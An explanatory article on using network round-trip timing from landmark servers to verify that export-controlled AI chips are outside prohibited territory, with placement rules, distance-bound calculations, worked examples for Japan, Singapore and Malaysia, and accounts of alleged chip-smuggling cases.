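# Where to place timing servers to tell which side of a border an AI chip is on

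## How the reply time to a known server limits where a chip can be

Delay-based location verification uses an ordinary network connection to check roughly where an AI chip is running. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the server. If the server is well inside a country and the reply is quick enough, the chip cannot be across the border.

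Export controls create the demand for such checks. The United States lets companies sell its most advanced AI chips to some countries and restricts or bars sales to others, above all China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these rules and changes them often. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS imposed licence requirements on certain advanced computing items bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. One chip may therefore be allowed where another is prohibited, so any check has to start from the rules for the chip in question.

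BIS has few ways of knowing where a chip goes after the exporter ships it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (September 2025) cites a Financial Times investigation which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months through South-East Asian ports. Often a shell company imports the chips legally into a third country, relabels them and ships them on. Inspectors can visit data centres, but visits are expensive and a determined smuggler can stage them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment which alleges that men linked to the server maker Super Micro set up non-working replicas, with serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped to China. Such a replica may fool an inspector, but it has no working chip to sign a reply to a timing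 server.

Satellite positioning works badly for locating AI chips because GPS signals often fail to penetrate data-centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, and because a chip's owner can fake them cheaply. Timing has attracted more interest and is now close to official use. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring on exported advanced chips, but it leaves the technique open. Nvidia is building its own system, which estimates location from communication delays to servers the company runs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported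 that Nvidia said on 30 November it would require neoclouds (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software.

### One check, step by step

The fullest early account of the method is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. A later implementation memo with the same title adds many of the practical steps.

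Each advanced AI chip contains its own cryptographic key, which it can use to prove which chip it is. This proof, called attestation, is the first step of a check. In the memo's scheme, the manufacturer issues every chip a signed certificate and stores it in a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that keeps secrets away from the rest of the machine. Firewalls normally block outside pings, so the chip's owner opens the data centre's firewall to the landmark servers. The chip then sets up an encrypted connection to one of them.

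The server now sends a challenge and starts its clock. The challenge must be something the chip could not have known beforehand, such as a random number. The chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. The server stops the clock, checks the signature against the chip's public key, and records the round-trip time (RTT), the number of milliseconds (ms) between sending the challenge and receiving the reply. Both readings come from the server's clock, so nobody has to trust a clock in the owner's building.

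One measurement is rarely enough, because congestion, queues and indirect routes all lengthen an RTT. None of them can shorten it below the time the signal physically needs, so the memo has each server take multiple measurements, typically 20, and keep the smallest.

The chip signs its reply because otherwise any computer near the server could answer in its name. Abdou and van Oorschot (2018) faced this problem in *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet*, where they designed a location check for web users, who carry no built-in key. A relay machine in the right place could answer for many users elsewhere, so they attached a small computational puzzle to each message to slow down any relay serving many cheats. A chip with its own key makes the puzzle unnecessary, because a relay near the server can only pass the challenge to the real chip and wait, and the detour adds to the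 RTT. The challenge must also be fresh, because if the owner could predict it, the chip could sign replies in advance and leave them with a computer next to the server.

All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that an owner who reads the key can load it onto another chip in a permitted place and let that chip answer. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising the chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead, but they have so far tested this only at small scale. Most AI accelerators also cannot run the network protocol themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server, the host, handles the traffic. The host must only relay messages that the accelerator has signed, or a host in one country could answer for an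 accelerator in another.

### From reply time to distance

A signal that goes out and comes back within a given RTT has covered, at most, its speed multiplied by the RTT. The chip cannot be farther away than half of that. The result is the distance bound:

distance bound = speed × RTT / 2

Light travels about 200 km per ms in fibre-optic cable and about 300 km per ms in a vacuum. Because the signal has to reach the chip and return, each millisecond of round-trip time (RTT) allows a distance of up to 100 km at fibre speed or 150 km at vacuum speed. A reply after 4 ms therefore puts the chip within 400 km of the server at fibre speed, or within 600 km at vacuum speed. IAPS writes the fibre version as D = T × 200, where T is the one-way time in milliseconds. Using the full RTT for T would double the bound.

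Estimating one-way delay as half the RTT assumes that the two directions are equally fast, but using half the RTT to bound the distance does not. Each leg takes at least as long as light needs to cover the straight-line distance, so the RTT is at least twice that time. Unequal legs only make the bound looser than it could be.

Abdou and van Oorschot try to recover some of this looseness. The smaller of the two one-way delays reflects distance better than the larger, they argue, since congestion or a circuitous route must have inflated the larger. A single server cannot measure one-way delays without trusting the other end's clock. They use three servers, A, B and C, with synchronised clocks. Each sends a time-stamped message to the client, which forwards it to the other two. For every pair of servers the system keeps the faster direction, which gives three sums: a + b, a + c and b + c, where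 a, b and c are the smaller one-way delays between the client and each server. Three equations in three unknowns have one solution, and for server A it is

a = ((a + b) + (a + c) − (b + c)) / 2

In their analysis, this estimate is likely to be closer to the smaller one-way delay than half the RTT is. But because it subtracts the last sum, it is weaker against a cheating client. A client that delays only the messages between B and C increases that sum, which lowers its computed delay to A. Their full test uses all three delays together, which limits the damage, but for a guarantee from one server, half the RTT is safer because added delay can only increase it.

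The signal speed to assume depends on the adversary. Ordinary traffic runs through fibre, so assuming fibre speed gives smaller circles and lets more compliant chips pass. But radio links and satellite lasers carry signals at close to vacuum speed for part of the way. If prohibited territory begins 400 km from a server, a test that assumes fibre speed accepts any reply under 4 ms. A chip just over the border with a straight vacuum-speed link could in principle answer in a little over 2.7 ms and pass. IAPS thinks such a link would take a great deal of effort and might gain little once the signal has switched from fibre to radio and back, so it treats assuming vacuum speed as a fallback if the threat becomes serious. After trying real ping times, IAPS guessed that this fallback would fail honest chips quite often, perhaps more than half the time, because their replies take too long even when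 they are nearby. That estimate comes from some trials with existing servers, and the failure rate depends heavily on where the servers are.

Still, only the vacuum figure of 300 km per ms is a limit that nobody can beat, so a rule for placing servers that is meant to hold against a state-backed smuggler should start from it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware controls, identifies the same constraint as the physical basis of the approach. It rates software versions as feasible in the near term, while versions built into hardware with strong tamper resistance still need research.

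### Why nearness is provable and remoteness is not

A chip's owner can easily delay a reply, for example by holding the packet for 10 ms or sending it around the world, but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away.

A server in Shanghai cannot show that a chip is outside China. A chip in Singapore replies slowly because it is far away, and a smuggled chip in nearby Suzhou can delay its reply to match. A fast reply would prove a violation, but any smuggler who knows about the server will add the delay. IAPS sees a further drawback in servers on Chinese soil, since Chinese state actors could gain physical access to the machines.

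The useful servers are therefore on the permitted side of the border, because the chip must prove that it is there. If a smuggled chip in Suzhou pings a server in Singapore, the reply time gives a large circle of places where the chip could be. Any delay the owner adds only makes the circle larger, so it always contains the chip's true position. IAPS sets a hard limit in milliseconds, beyond which the check cannot rule out prohibited territory. O'Gara and colleagues would have regulators assume the worst about a chip that exceeds the limit.

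Assuming the worst does not mean concluding that the owner is a smuggler. An overloaded router or a broken cable gives the same result. The memo *Location Verification for AI Chips* would flag a chip only after suspicious readings recur over hours or days, and then check network routes and ask internet providers before anyone opens an investigation. A pass needs much less, since one genuine fast reply settles where the chip was at that moment. Repetition thus protects honest owners from false alarms without giving a distant chip extra chances, as no number of attempts will bring it a reply faster than light. (This takes for granted that the server reports its position and its readings truthfully.)

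A missing reply, like a slow one, does little to limit where a chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald stress that the method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network. A diversion during shipping or storage goes undetected until the chip fails to report from where it should be.

### Where the server has to stand

Call the straight-line distance from a landmark server to the nearest prohibited territory the border distance, B. A reply passes the exclusion test if its distance bound is smaller than B, because then the whole circle around the server lies clear of prohibited territory. At vacuum speed this sets a time limit on the reply:

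RTT < 2B / 300 ms

An honest chip has to meet this limit through real equipment. Its signal travels along a cable of length L, the path length, at fibre speed, and then spends some time p in the chip, its host computer and the network equipment. Its reply takes

RTT = 2L / 200 + p ms

Putting the second expression into the first and multiplying through by 100 gives the placement rule:

L < 2B / 3 − 100p km

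The factor of two-thirds arises because the signal travels through glass, while the limit is calculated using the speed of light in a vacuum. The second term accounts for processing time. Light in fibre covers 200 km in one millisecond, 100 out and 100 back, so each millisecond that the chip and its surroundings spend on the reply shortens the server's reach by 100 km of cable. When the border is close, whether a check works at all can depend on how much of the chip's signing work falls inside the timed exchange.

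| Border distance B | Time limit | Longest cable, p = 0.1 ms | Longest cable, p = 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 0.2 ms | 10 km | none |
| 400 km | 2.7 ms | 257 km | 167 km |
| 2,000 km | 13.3 ms | 1,323 km | 1,233 km |

At 2,000 km, processing time hardly matters. At 400 km, the slower setup loses about a third of its reach. At 30 km, it fails even with the server in the same rack, because its 1 ms of processing is five times the time limit.

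These are lengths of cable, and cable seldom runs straight. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart. With a detour of that proportion, the 167 km in the table would be about 113 km on the map. Routes inside a single city can be much more or much less direct than this, which is why IAPS wants servers to have direct data-centre connections with as few routing steps as possible.

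IAPS states a similar coverage rule, under which a location is in coverage if it is more than D from every restricted location. The distance has to be measured from the server, since the circle is centred there. If it is measured from the chip, the rule can pass a chip whose circle crosses the border on the far side of the server from the chip.

Under the placement rule, a server can be farther from the chip if it is behind the chip, on the side away from the border, than if it is in front, between the chip and the border. Take a chip 400 km from the border, with p at 1 ms and a straight cable. A server in front can be at most 100 km from the chip, because each step towards the border shortens B and lengthens L. A server behind can be up to 500 km away, because each step away from the border lengthens both. In general, for a chip x km from the border, the limits in km are 0.4x − 60p in front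 and 2x − 300p behind, with p in ms. If the cable is 1.5 times as long as the straight line, the limits in the example fall to 77 km and 200 km, which still favours placing servers behind the chip rather than along the border.

A chip too close to the border cannot pass, wherever the server is placed. If the server is in the same room as the chip, L is zero and B equals x, the chip's own distance to the border, so the rule becomes x > 150p. With 1 ms of processing, a chip less than 150 km from prohibited territory can never pass, and with 0.1 ms the limit is 15 km. Adding servers does not change this, because every circle extends at least 150p km past the chip in every direction, wherever its centre is.

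### Using several servers together

When several servers time the same chip, each reply time gives a circle around that server, and the chip must be inside all of the circles. O'Gara and colleagues describe this intersection as the straightforward way to combine measurements. The exclusion test requires every prohibited point to lie outside at least one circle, so it can succeed even if every circle crosses the border.

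Suppose a country is 1,000 km wide from west to east, with prohibited territory beyond both ends. Two landmark servers stand 600 km apart, one 200 km inside each border, and the chip is midway between them. With straight cables and 0.5 ms of processing, its replies take 3.5 ms, which puts it inside a circle of radius 525 km around each server. Neither circle alone can show that the chip is inside the country, because each extends more than 300 km past the nearer border. But the prohibited land beyond each border is at least 800 km from the farther server, so it lies outside that server's circle. The two circles overlap only in a lens-shaped area that extends 225 km west and east of the chip, all of it in permitted territory.

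The lens is much longer from north to south, extending about 430 km from the chip each way. If prohibited territory began 400 km due north of the chip, its nearest point would be 500 km from each server, inside both circles, and the chip would fail again. A third server 300 km south of the chip would fix this, because that northern point is 700 km away from it. Each stretch of prohibited territory needs a server in roughly the opposite direction from the chip. Placing a second server next to the first adds little, because their circles are nearly the same.

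### Estimates that learn from typical delays

Everything so far rests on a physical maximum. Most research on locating computers through network delays instead uses the network's usual behavior to estimate where a machine probably is.

The usual procedure starts with calibration, in which servers at known places ping each other repeatedly to pair each measured delay with a true distance. The system fits a curve for its region to these pairs. The memo *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends a curve that gives a maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95% of the observed pairs fall below it. Real routes are slower than light in a vacuum, and usually slower than light in a straight fibre, so the circles drawn around each server from this curve are much smaller than those calculated from the speed of light. The memo reports research with location errors within about 100 km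 in Europe, using 80 servers. IAPS mentions a median error below 10 km where servers are plentiful and well spread, but a median doesn't limit how large the errors are in the worst half of cases, which are the ones that matter in a smuggling check.

Suppose a curve learned from network traffic in some region shows that an RTT of 10 ms nearly always means a distance of less than 600 km. The physical bound at vacuum speed is 1,500 km. If prohibited territory begins 800 km from the server, a chip with a 10 ms RTT passes under the learned curve but not under the physical bound. A smuggler could then put a chip 800 km away and lease a direct optical fibre to a point near the server. The signal would need 8 ms for the round trip, leaving 2 ms for processing. The chip would pass under the learned curve because its connection is better than those the curve was learned from.

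Such lines can be rented as dark fibre, which is installed cable that the owner rents out for private use. IAPS gives a rough estimate of $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. Much of the literature assumes, often without comment, that adversaries will not use dark fibre, but IAPS lists it among the main ways to make a chip look closer than it is. IAPS is right when distance is estimated from a learned curve. A bound at plain fibre speed already allows for a straight, empty cable, so a chip on dark fibre cannot be farther away than the bound. A bound at vacuum speed leaves more margin, because light travels about a third slower in fibre.

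Position estimates are also vulnerable to added delay, whereas delay can only loosen a distance bound. If a system looks for the single most likely position, a chip can shift the result away from its true location by delaying its replies to some servers and not others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues in which added delay moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Calibration still shows regulators what reply times an honest chip in a given city should achieve, and so whether a time limit is realistic there. It can also identify chips that deserve further inquiry, but only the bound can guarantee that a chip is outside prohibited territory.

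### Three questions a check can ask

The same reply times can serve different purposes, and the servers a regulator needs depend on which question is being put.

The least demanding question is whether the chip is outside prohibited territory, which the exclusion test answers. A chip that passes could be in any permitted country within range. For example, a chip sold to a firm in Japan and resold in Australia without notice would still pass if a server near its new location could time it. The test also doesn't show who is using the chip. That now matters because the November 2026 rule described by National Law Review also restricts data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

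It is harder to confirm that a chip is in the country its owner states. The geometry is the same, but every foreign country now counts as prohibited territory, so B shrinks to the distance to the nearest border. A server at the centre of a round country with a radius of 200 km could confirm the location of a chip up to 123 km of cable away if processing takes 0.1 ms, but only up to 33 km away if it takes 1 ms. A weaker test is whether the timing is consistent with the stated location. This is much easier to pass, even for a cheat, because a chip that delays its replies widens its circles until they include the place it claims.

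Abdou and van Oorschot built a test for stated locations that falls between these two. Three servers surround the place a web user claims to be, and the system compares the user's delays with the delays among the servers, without converting delays into distances. They tested it on 80 machines of a research network in North America, using 34 different triangles, the smallest equal in area to a circle with a radius of 100 km. For machines not too close to a triangle's edge, the test wrongly accepted 1% and wrongly rejected 2%. These error rates are low, but the machines had ordinary connections. The acceptance condition relies on typical delays, so a private line could make the test fail in the way described above.

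The hardest thing to check is whether a chip is at its registered site. This requires a chip registry, a record of who owns each chip and at which address, and timing cannot confirm an address. Even with a server in the same building, 0.1 ms of processing time means the chip could be anywhere within 15 km, a circle large enough to include every data centre in a large city. Timing can, however, detect a change. IAPS, crediting the idea to the researcher Lennart Heim, suggests recording a chip's usual reply time and investigating if it suddenly rises or falls. A new cable or provider could have the same effect as a move, so a change is only a reason to ask questions. Somebody has to see the chip to confirm where it is. Avellar and Grunewald propose a cheaper way to do this than sending inspectors, in which a regulator picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship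 those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate.

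## Tokyo, Osaka and Shanghai: the worked example from the 2024 proposal

IAPS illustrated its method in 2024 with two imaginary chips and real ping times. In both cases a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the closest landmark server is in Osaka. The first company installs its chip in a data centre in central Tokyo. The second resells its chip to a restricted Chinese firm, which runs it in Shanghai.

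The ping times come from WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics*, a public table of ping times between the network-testing company's servers around the world. For Tokyo and Osaka, IAPS uses a one-way time of 4.665 ms, which at fibre speed puts the chip within 933 km of the server. IAPS draws a circle of that radius on a map and concludes that the chip cannot plausibly be in China. For Shanghai and Osaka, the one-way time is 24.24 ms, which puts the chip within 4,848 km. That circle covers nearly all of China as well as Japan, so IAPS cannot rule out China and recommends further investigation.

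The method has less room for error than the wide gap between the two bounds suggests. For the Tokyo chip, the margin depends on the distance from the Osaka server to the nearest part of China, which is closer than Shanghai's roughly 1,360 km.

### The nearest Chinese territory is in Jilin

The closest point in China to Osaka is in Jilin province, where the Chinese, North Korean and Russian borders meet on the Tumen River. It is about 960 km in a straight line from the centre of Osaka, 27 km outside the 933 km circle. The Tokyo chip responds in 9.33 ms, and a round trip between Osaka and that point at fibre speed would take at least 9.6 ms.

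The inputs are not accurate enough to support a margin of 27 km. TeleGeography's *It's Time To Learn About Latency* gives the speed of light in fibre as roughly 203,000 km per second, slightly more than the round figure IAPS uses. That speed raises the bound to 947 km, which removes half the margin. The server's position is also uncertain. WonderProxy's *A day in the life of the Internet*, which describes the same kind of ping records, explains that the coordinates on file are generally those of the city, and that the company often names a server after a nearby major city. One server listed under João Pessoa, on the Brazilian coast, is in Patos, about 270 km inland. If the Osaka server were 30 km closer to Jilin than the city centre is, the Tokyo chip would fail.

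A ping between two servers also leaves out the time a chip needs to sign the challenge before replying. If signing and the extra handling add 1 ms, the Tokyo chip replies in 10.33 ms and its circle grows to 1,033 km, about 70 km past the border. To pass, the chip would have to do all the extra work in less than 0.3 ms.

### North Korea and Russia

The circle also covers a good deal of North Korea, whose nearest coast, at the eastern end of the border with South Korea, is about 770 km from Osaka. IAPS dismisses this problem in a footnote for two reasons. North Korea is so poorly connected to the global internet that a signal from a chip there would be very unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 ms one way. Such a chip would also stand out for other reasons, such as a suspicious source address or an odd network route.

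This is a reasonable judgement about ordinary smugglers, but it depends on the current state of North Korea's network. The physical limit doesn't support it, because a straight fibre from that coast could carry a reply in 7.7 ms, well under the Tokyo chip's 9.33 ms. A regulator who accepts the argument is relying on the typical state of a network, as the learned estimates described earlier do, though that is fairly safe here.

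Russia is harder to rule out. The southern tip of its Pacific mainland, near the port of Nakhodka, is about 910 km from Osaka, so the 933 km circle includes a strip of Russian coast roughly 20 km deep. IAPS lists Russia among the restricted countries but does not discuss it in this example, and Russia, unlike North Korea, is not cut off from the internet. Even if signals are assumed to travel at fibre speed, the Osaka server's measurement shows only that the Tokyo chip is not in China.

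### Averages, minima and halved round trips

IAPS describes its ping times as averages, and WonderNetwork confirms that each figure in its table is the average of 30 pings. A real check would use the fastest reply instead. WonderNetwork also publishes pages for individual city pairs, and one of them, *Global Ping Statistics Yangon and Osaka*, lists a minimum of 135.8 ms alongside the average of 136.9 ms.

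Using average round-trip times instead of minimums makes the honest chip's circle larger than it should be, but probably not by much. In the Yangon record and WonderProxy's five sample records, all for long routes with round trips of over 100 ms, the minimum is 0.2 to 1.8 ms below the average. Taking 1 ms off the Tokyo chip's time would shrink its circle to 833 km. The circle would then be farther from China and no longer reach Russia, but it would still reach North Korea.

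The records list round-trip times, so the one-way figures in the example must be half of those. If IAPS had mistaken a 4.665 ms round trip for a one-way time, the true bound would be only 466 km and the Tokyo chip would pass easily. This is unlikely because other measurements of the same route, given below, are all longer than 4.665 ms, and most are closer to 9.33 ms.

### The same reply at vacuum speed

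At 300 km per ms, the Tokyo chip's reply gives a bound of 1,400 km. The circle now extends 440 km past the Jilin border and includes Shanghai. The Tokyo chip therefore fails the test, and its reply time no longer distinguishes it from a chip in Shanghai, where the example places the smuggled one. To show that it was outside China, it would have to reply within 6.4 ms, almost 3 ms faster than it did. Its minimum reply time is unlikely to be that far below its average.

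Under the stricter speed, a smuggler would need a long radio or laser link to beat the Osaka limit. Suppose the smuggler puts a chip right on the Jilin border, with 1 ms of processing. Over perfectly straight fibre to Osaka, the reply takes 10.6 ms, which exceeds the fibre-speed limit of 9.6 ms. Each kilometre moved from fibre to radio or laser saves about 0.003 ms on the round trip, so about 300 km of the 960 km would have to run at vacuum speed to bring the reply under the limit. Because China has no coast on the Sea of Japan, the line would have to cross about 15 km of Russian or North Korean land and then several hundred kilometres of open sea. A state could build such a link, but it would cost far more than the dark fibre that IAPS expects smugglers to rent.

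The Shanghai chip is easier to judge. Even over a straight fibre, the round trip from Shanghai to Osaka would take 13.6 ms, so the chip could not answer by cable within the 9.6 ms limit. Over a straight link at vacuum speed, the round trip could in principle take about 9.1 ms, leaving half a millisecond for everything else. IAPS's second conclusion therefore holds unless the link is almost perfect. Its first conclusion, that the Tokyo chip is outside China, holds only at fibre speed, and by a small margin.

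### Why 396 km looks like 933

Tokyo and Osaka are 396 km apart in a straight line, according to *Looking at AWS Inter-Region Latency Through "Distance"*, an article by the developer Aki that compares distances with delays between Amazon Web Services (AWS) data-centre regions. The 933 km bound, which would be the cable's length if equipment and queues added no delay, is about 2.4 times as long. A round trip through a straight fibre would take about 4 ms. The other 5.4 ms comes from detours in the cable, network equipment and queues, but the ping time alone is not enough to tell how much each contributes.

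Measured round trips tend to exceed the theoretical minimum by a larger factor on short routes than on long ones, because some of the delay is the same at any distance. In Aki's figures for the AWS network, the round trip between Tokyo and Osaka is about 2.1 times the minimum, while between Tokyo and Oregon, 7,793 km away, it is less than 1.3 times. Tokyo to Ireland is an exception at 2.1 times, which suggests a long detour.

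This inflation determines whether the Osaka server can work at vacuum speed. With 1 ms of processing, the placement rule allows at most 540 km of cable between the chip and a server 960 km from China. A fairly direct cable between Tokyo and Osaka could be short enough. If North Korea counts as prohibited territory, the limit falls to about 413 km, which is probably too short for any real cable between the two cities.

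### Other measurements of the same route

Cloud companies publish the delays between their Tokyo and Osaka regions. When AWS opened its Osaka region to all customers in 2021, it gave a typical latency to Tokyo of 5 to 8 ms. It did not say whether this was a round trip, but Aki later obtained a round trip of 8.09 ms from AWS's own monitoring tool. A second tool, CloudPing, gave 12.91 ms, but it times the opening of a connection between small programs in each region, which may add some delay. Microsoft reports a median round trip of 12 ms between its Japan East (Tokyo area) and Japan West (Osaka area) regions for the 30 days to 29 June 2025.

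The table shows whether each measurement would clear the Tokyo chip of being in China, taking the border as 960 km from Osaka.

| Measurement | Round trip | Bound at fibre speed | Bound at vacuum speed | Clear of China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS, average | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km | At fibre speed, by 27 km |
| AWS, typical | 5–8 ms | 500–800 km | 750–1,200 km | At fibre speed; at vacuum speed if under 6.4 ms |
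| Aki, AWS monitoring tool | 8.09 ms | 809 km | 1,214 km | At fibre speed |
| Aki, CloudPing | 12.91 ms | 1,291 km | 1,937 km | No |
| Microsoft, median | 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | No |

None of these figures is a minimum, so a server that kept the fastest of 20 replies would record somewhat shorter times. But if the test assumes signals travel at fibre speed, the same honest chip passes or fails depending on whose network carries its reply. On Microsoft's network, the reply would have to arrive 2.4 ms sooner to pass. If the test assumes vacuum speed, only times in the lower part of the AWS range pass.

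There are fewer public figures for Shanghai. WonderNetwork shows no value for some city pairs and gives national firewalls as one possible reason. Areapac's *Líneas Dedicadas* puts pings from Shanghai to Tokyo over ordinary broadband at 60 to 150 ms or more. Areapac sells leased lines, so it has an interest in making the public internet look slow, but even its lowest figure is several times the limit. The nearest Chinese city on the AWS list is Hong Kong, at 38 ms from Osaka. A Chinese chip on an ordinary connection would fail by a wide margin, so almost all the uncertainty in the example is about whether an honest chip would pass.

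### Putting a server in Tokyo

IAPS left Tokyo without a server for the sake of the exercise. The same report recommends roughly one server per major city or subregion in East Asia. Adding one in Tokyo removes the problem, because that server is close to the chip and farther from all three prohibited countries.

| | Server in Osaka | Server in Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to North Korea | 770 km | 1,040 km |
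| Distance to Russia | 910 km | 940 km |
| Distance to China | 960 km | 1,080 km |
| Time limit at vacuum speed, China only | 6.4 ms | 7.2 ms |
| Time limit at vacuum speed, all three | 5.1 ms | 6.3 ms |
| Longest cable, all three, 1 ms of processing | 413 km | 527 km |

If the chip is 50 km of cable from the Tokyo server and needs 1 ms for processing, it answers in 1.5 ms, which puts it within 225 km of the server even at vacuum speed. The regulator then doesn't have to choose between the two speeds or make a separate argument about North Korea's internet. The reply could take four times as long and still pass, so the regulator could also set a stricter limit, say 3 ms, which would show that the chip is within 450 km of Tokyo.

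How far the Tokyo server's coverage extends beyond the city depends on the network routes. If connections elsewhere in Japan were as slow for their length as the one in IAPS's example, a 6.3 ms limit would cover places up to about 270 km away in a straight line, which includes Nagoya but not Sendai. At the lower end of the AWS range, it would cover about 500 km. Osaka's distance from Tokyo is between those two figures, so Osaka should keep its own server. That server could also handle Nagoya and Hiroshima, which AWS lists as 2 to 5 ms from Osaka.

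Sapporo is too far from both the Tokyo and Osaka servers. It is about 830 km from Tokyo, farther than the longest cable the limit allows even with no processing time, and AWS puts it at 14 to 17 ms from Osaka. It would need its own server, with a much shorter time limit of 2.1 ms because the Russian island of Sakhalin is only about 320 km away. With 1 ms of processing, the chip could be at most 113 km of cable from that server.

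## Singapore and Malaysia: neighbours that are both far from China

Osaka is 960 km from the nearest Chinese territory. Singapore is about 1,970 km from the nearest Chinese territory, the southern tip of the island of Hainan, so a chip that is really in Singapore has much more time to reply than one in Osaka. Regulators still worry about Singapore and Malaysia because US prosecutors allege that smugglers have repeatedly sent chips to China through these two countries and Thailand.

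### The charges

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 press release, summarises the indictment in the largest case, the one with the replica servers. The indictment alleges that an unnamed South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, used false papers to present itself as their user, and had a logistics firm repack servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

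Other US cases involve similar routes. In November 2025 the Department of Justice charged four people with exporting Nvidia chips through Malaysia and Thailand, using a Florida estate agency that had never handled a property deal as a front. Prosecutors told the court that the scheme sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China, according to Fortune (2026). In another case, the Department of Justice alleges that three people named Thai companies as the buyers of servers meant for China. In the most recent charges, dated 1 October 2026, prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, a Californian computer dealer, of sending servers worth $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

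Singapore has its own case, but the charges there are about deceiving suppliers. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reported that servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia. In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* adds that his two companies had bought 917 servers, worth more than $100 million, in 41 transactions. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) gives China as the alleged destination, but the police account that Chua and Fakti relay traces the servers only as far as Malaysia.

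All of these are allegations. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty in the US replica case, and Alan Wei, an executive charged in Singapore, has also pleaded not guilty. Nobody knows the total volume of smuggling. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smuggled chips provide up to 40% of China's capacity for training AI models. The 40% figure is the top of a range, and GeoComply sells location technology.

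### Showing that a chip is outside China

Hainan is 1,970 km from Singapore, so a Singapore server can accept any reply that takes less than 13.1 ms. A signal could not make the round trip to Hainan in that time even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If processing takes 1 ms, the placement rule allows up to 1,213 km of cable between the server and the chip.

The table shows what one server in Singapore could do for chips in both countries. The reply times are calculated, not measured, and assume 1 ms of processing and a cable 1.5 times as long as the straight-line distance.

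| Chip's location | Distance from server | Reply time | Bound at vacuum speed | Clear of Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurong, Singapore | 20 km | 1.3 ms | 195 km | Yes |
| Sedenak, Johor | 60 km | 1.9 ms | 285 km | Yes |
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 5.5 ms | 825 km | Yes |
| Penang | 600 km | 10.0 ms | 1,500 km | Yes |
| Kuching, Borneo | 730 km | 12.0 ms | 1,790 km | Yes, narrowly |
| Kota Kinabalu, Borneo | 1,450 km | 22.8 ms | 3,410 km | No |

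Chips in Singapore, the Malaysian state of Johor and Kuala Lumpur all pass easily. Even if the connection to Kuala Lumpur were as slow for its length as the one between Tokyo and Osaka, a chip there would answer in about 8.2 ms. It would fail only if the cable were four times as long as the straight-line distance. Kota Kinabalu needs its own server, because an answer from there to Singapore would take 14.5 ms even over a perfectly straight fibre.

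A chip in southern China could not produce such replies over fibre. Over a straight cable, the round trip to Singapore would take 19.7 ms from Hainan and 26 ms from Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. Radio or laser links would not help either, because the 13.1 ms limit already assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. GeoComply also uses the example of a server in Singapore timing a chip in Malaysia.

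Some places that a regulator may want to exclude are closer than Hainan. China occupies several reefs in the Spratly Islands, the nearest about 1,300 km from Singapore, and counting them would cut the time limit to 8.7 ms. A hidden data centre on a reef is unlikely, but the rule may also bar the chip from Myanmar, which is under a US arms embargo. Myanmar's southern tip is about 1,120 km from Singapore, which gives a limit of 7.5 ms. A chip in Kuala Lumpur would still meet that limit if its cable route to Singapore were fairly direct, but not if the route were as roundabout as the one between Tokyo and Osaka. This is a good reason to put a second server in Kuala Lumpur, where local replies would take a millisecond or two.

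Routing affects these times more than distance does. Many of the region's submarine cables land in Singapore, so traffic between two Malaysian networks can travel there and back. This adds no delay if the landmark server is in Singapore, because the reply is going there anyway. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a reply from Sedenak that went through Singapore first would take about 6.4 ms instead of 4.9 ms, still far below the 12.5 ms between Kuala Lumpur and Hainan.

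The opposite detour would be worse. If a Johor data centre's internet provider connected to other networks only in Kuala Lumpur, the reply to Singapore would travel about 900 km of cable instead of 90 km, and take 10 ms. The circle of the chip's possible locations would still not reach Hainan, but it would be five times as wide. Routing also makes network records a poor substitute for timing, since a machine in Malaysia can quite normally have a Singapore internet address or a Singapore router on its path.

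### When it matters which side of the strait a chip is on

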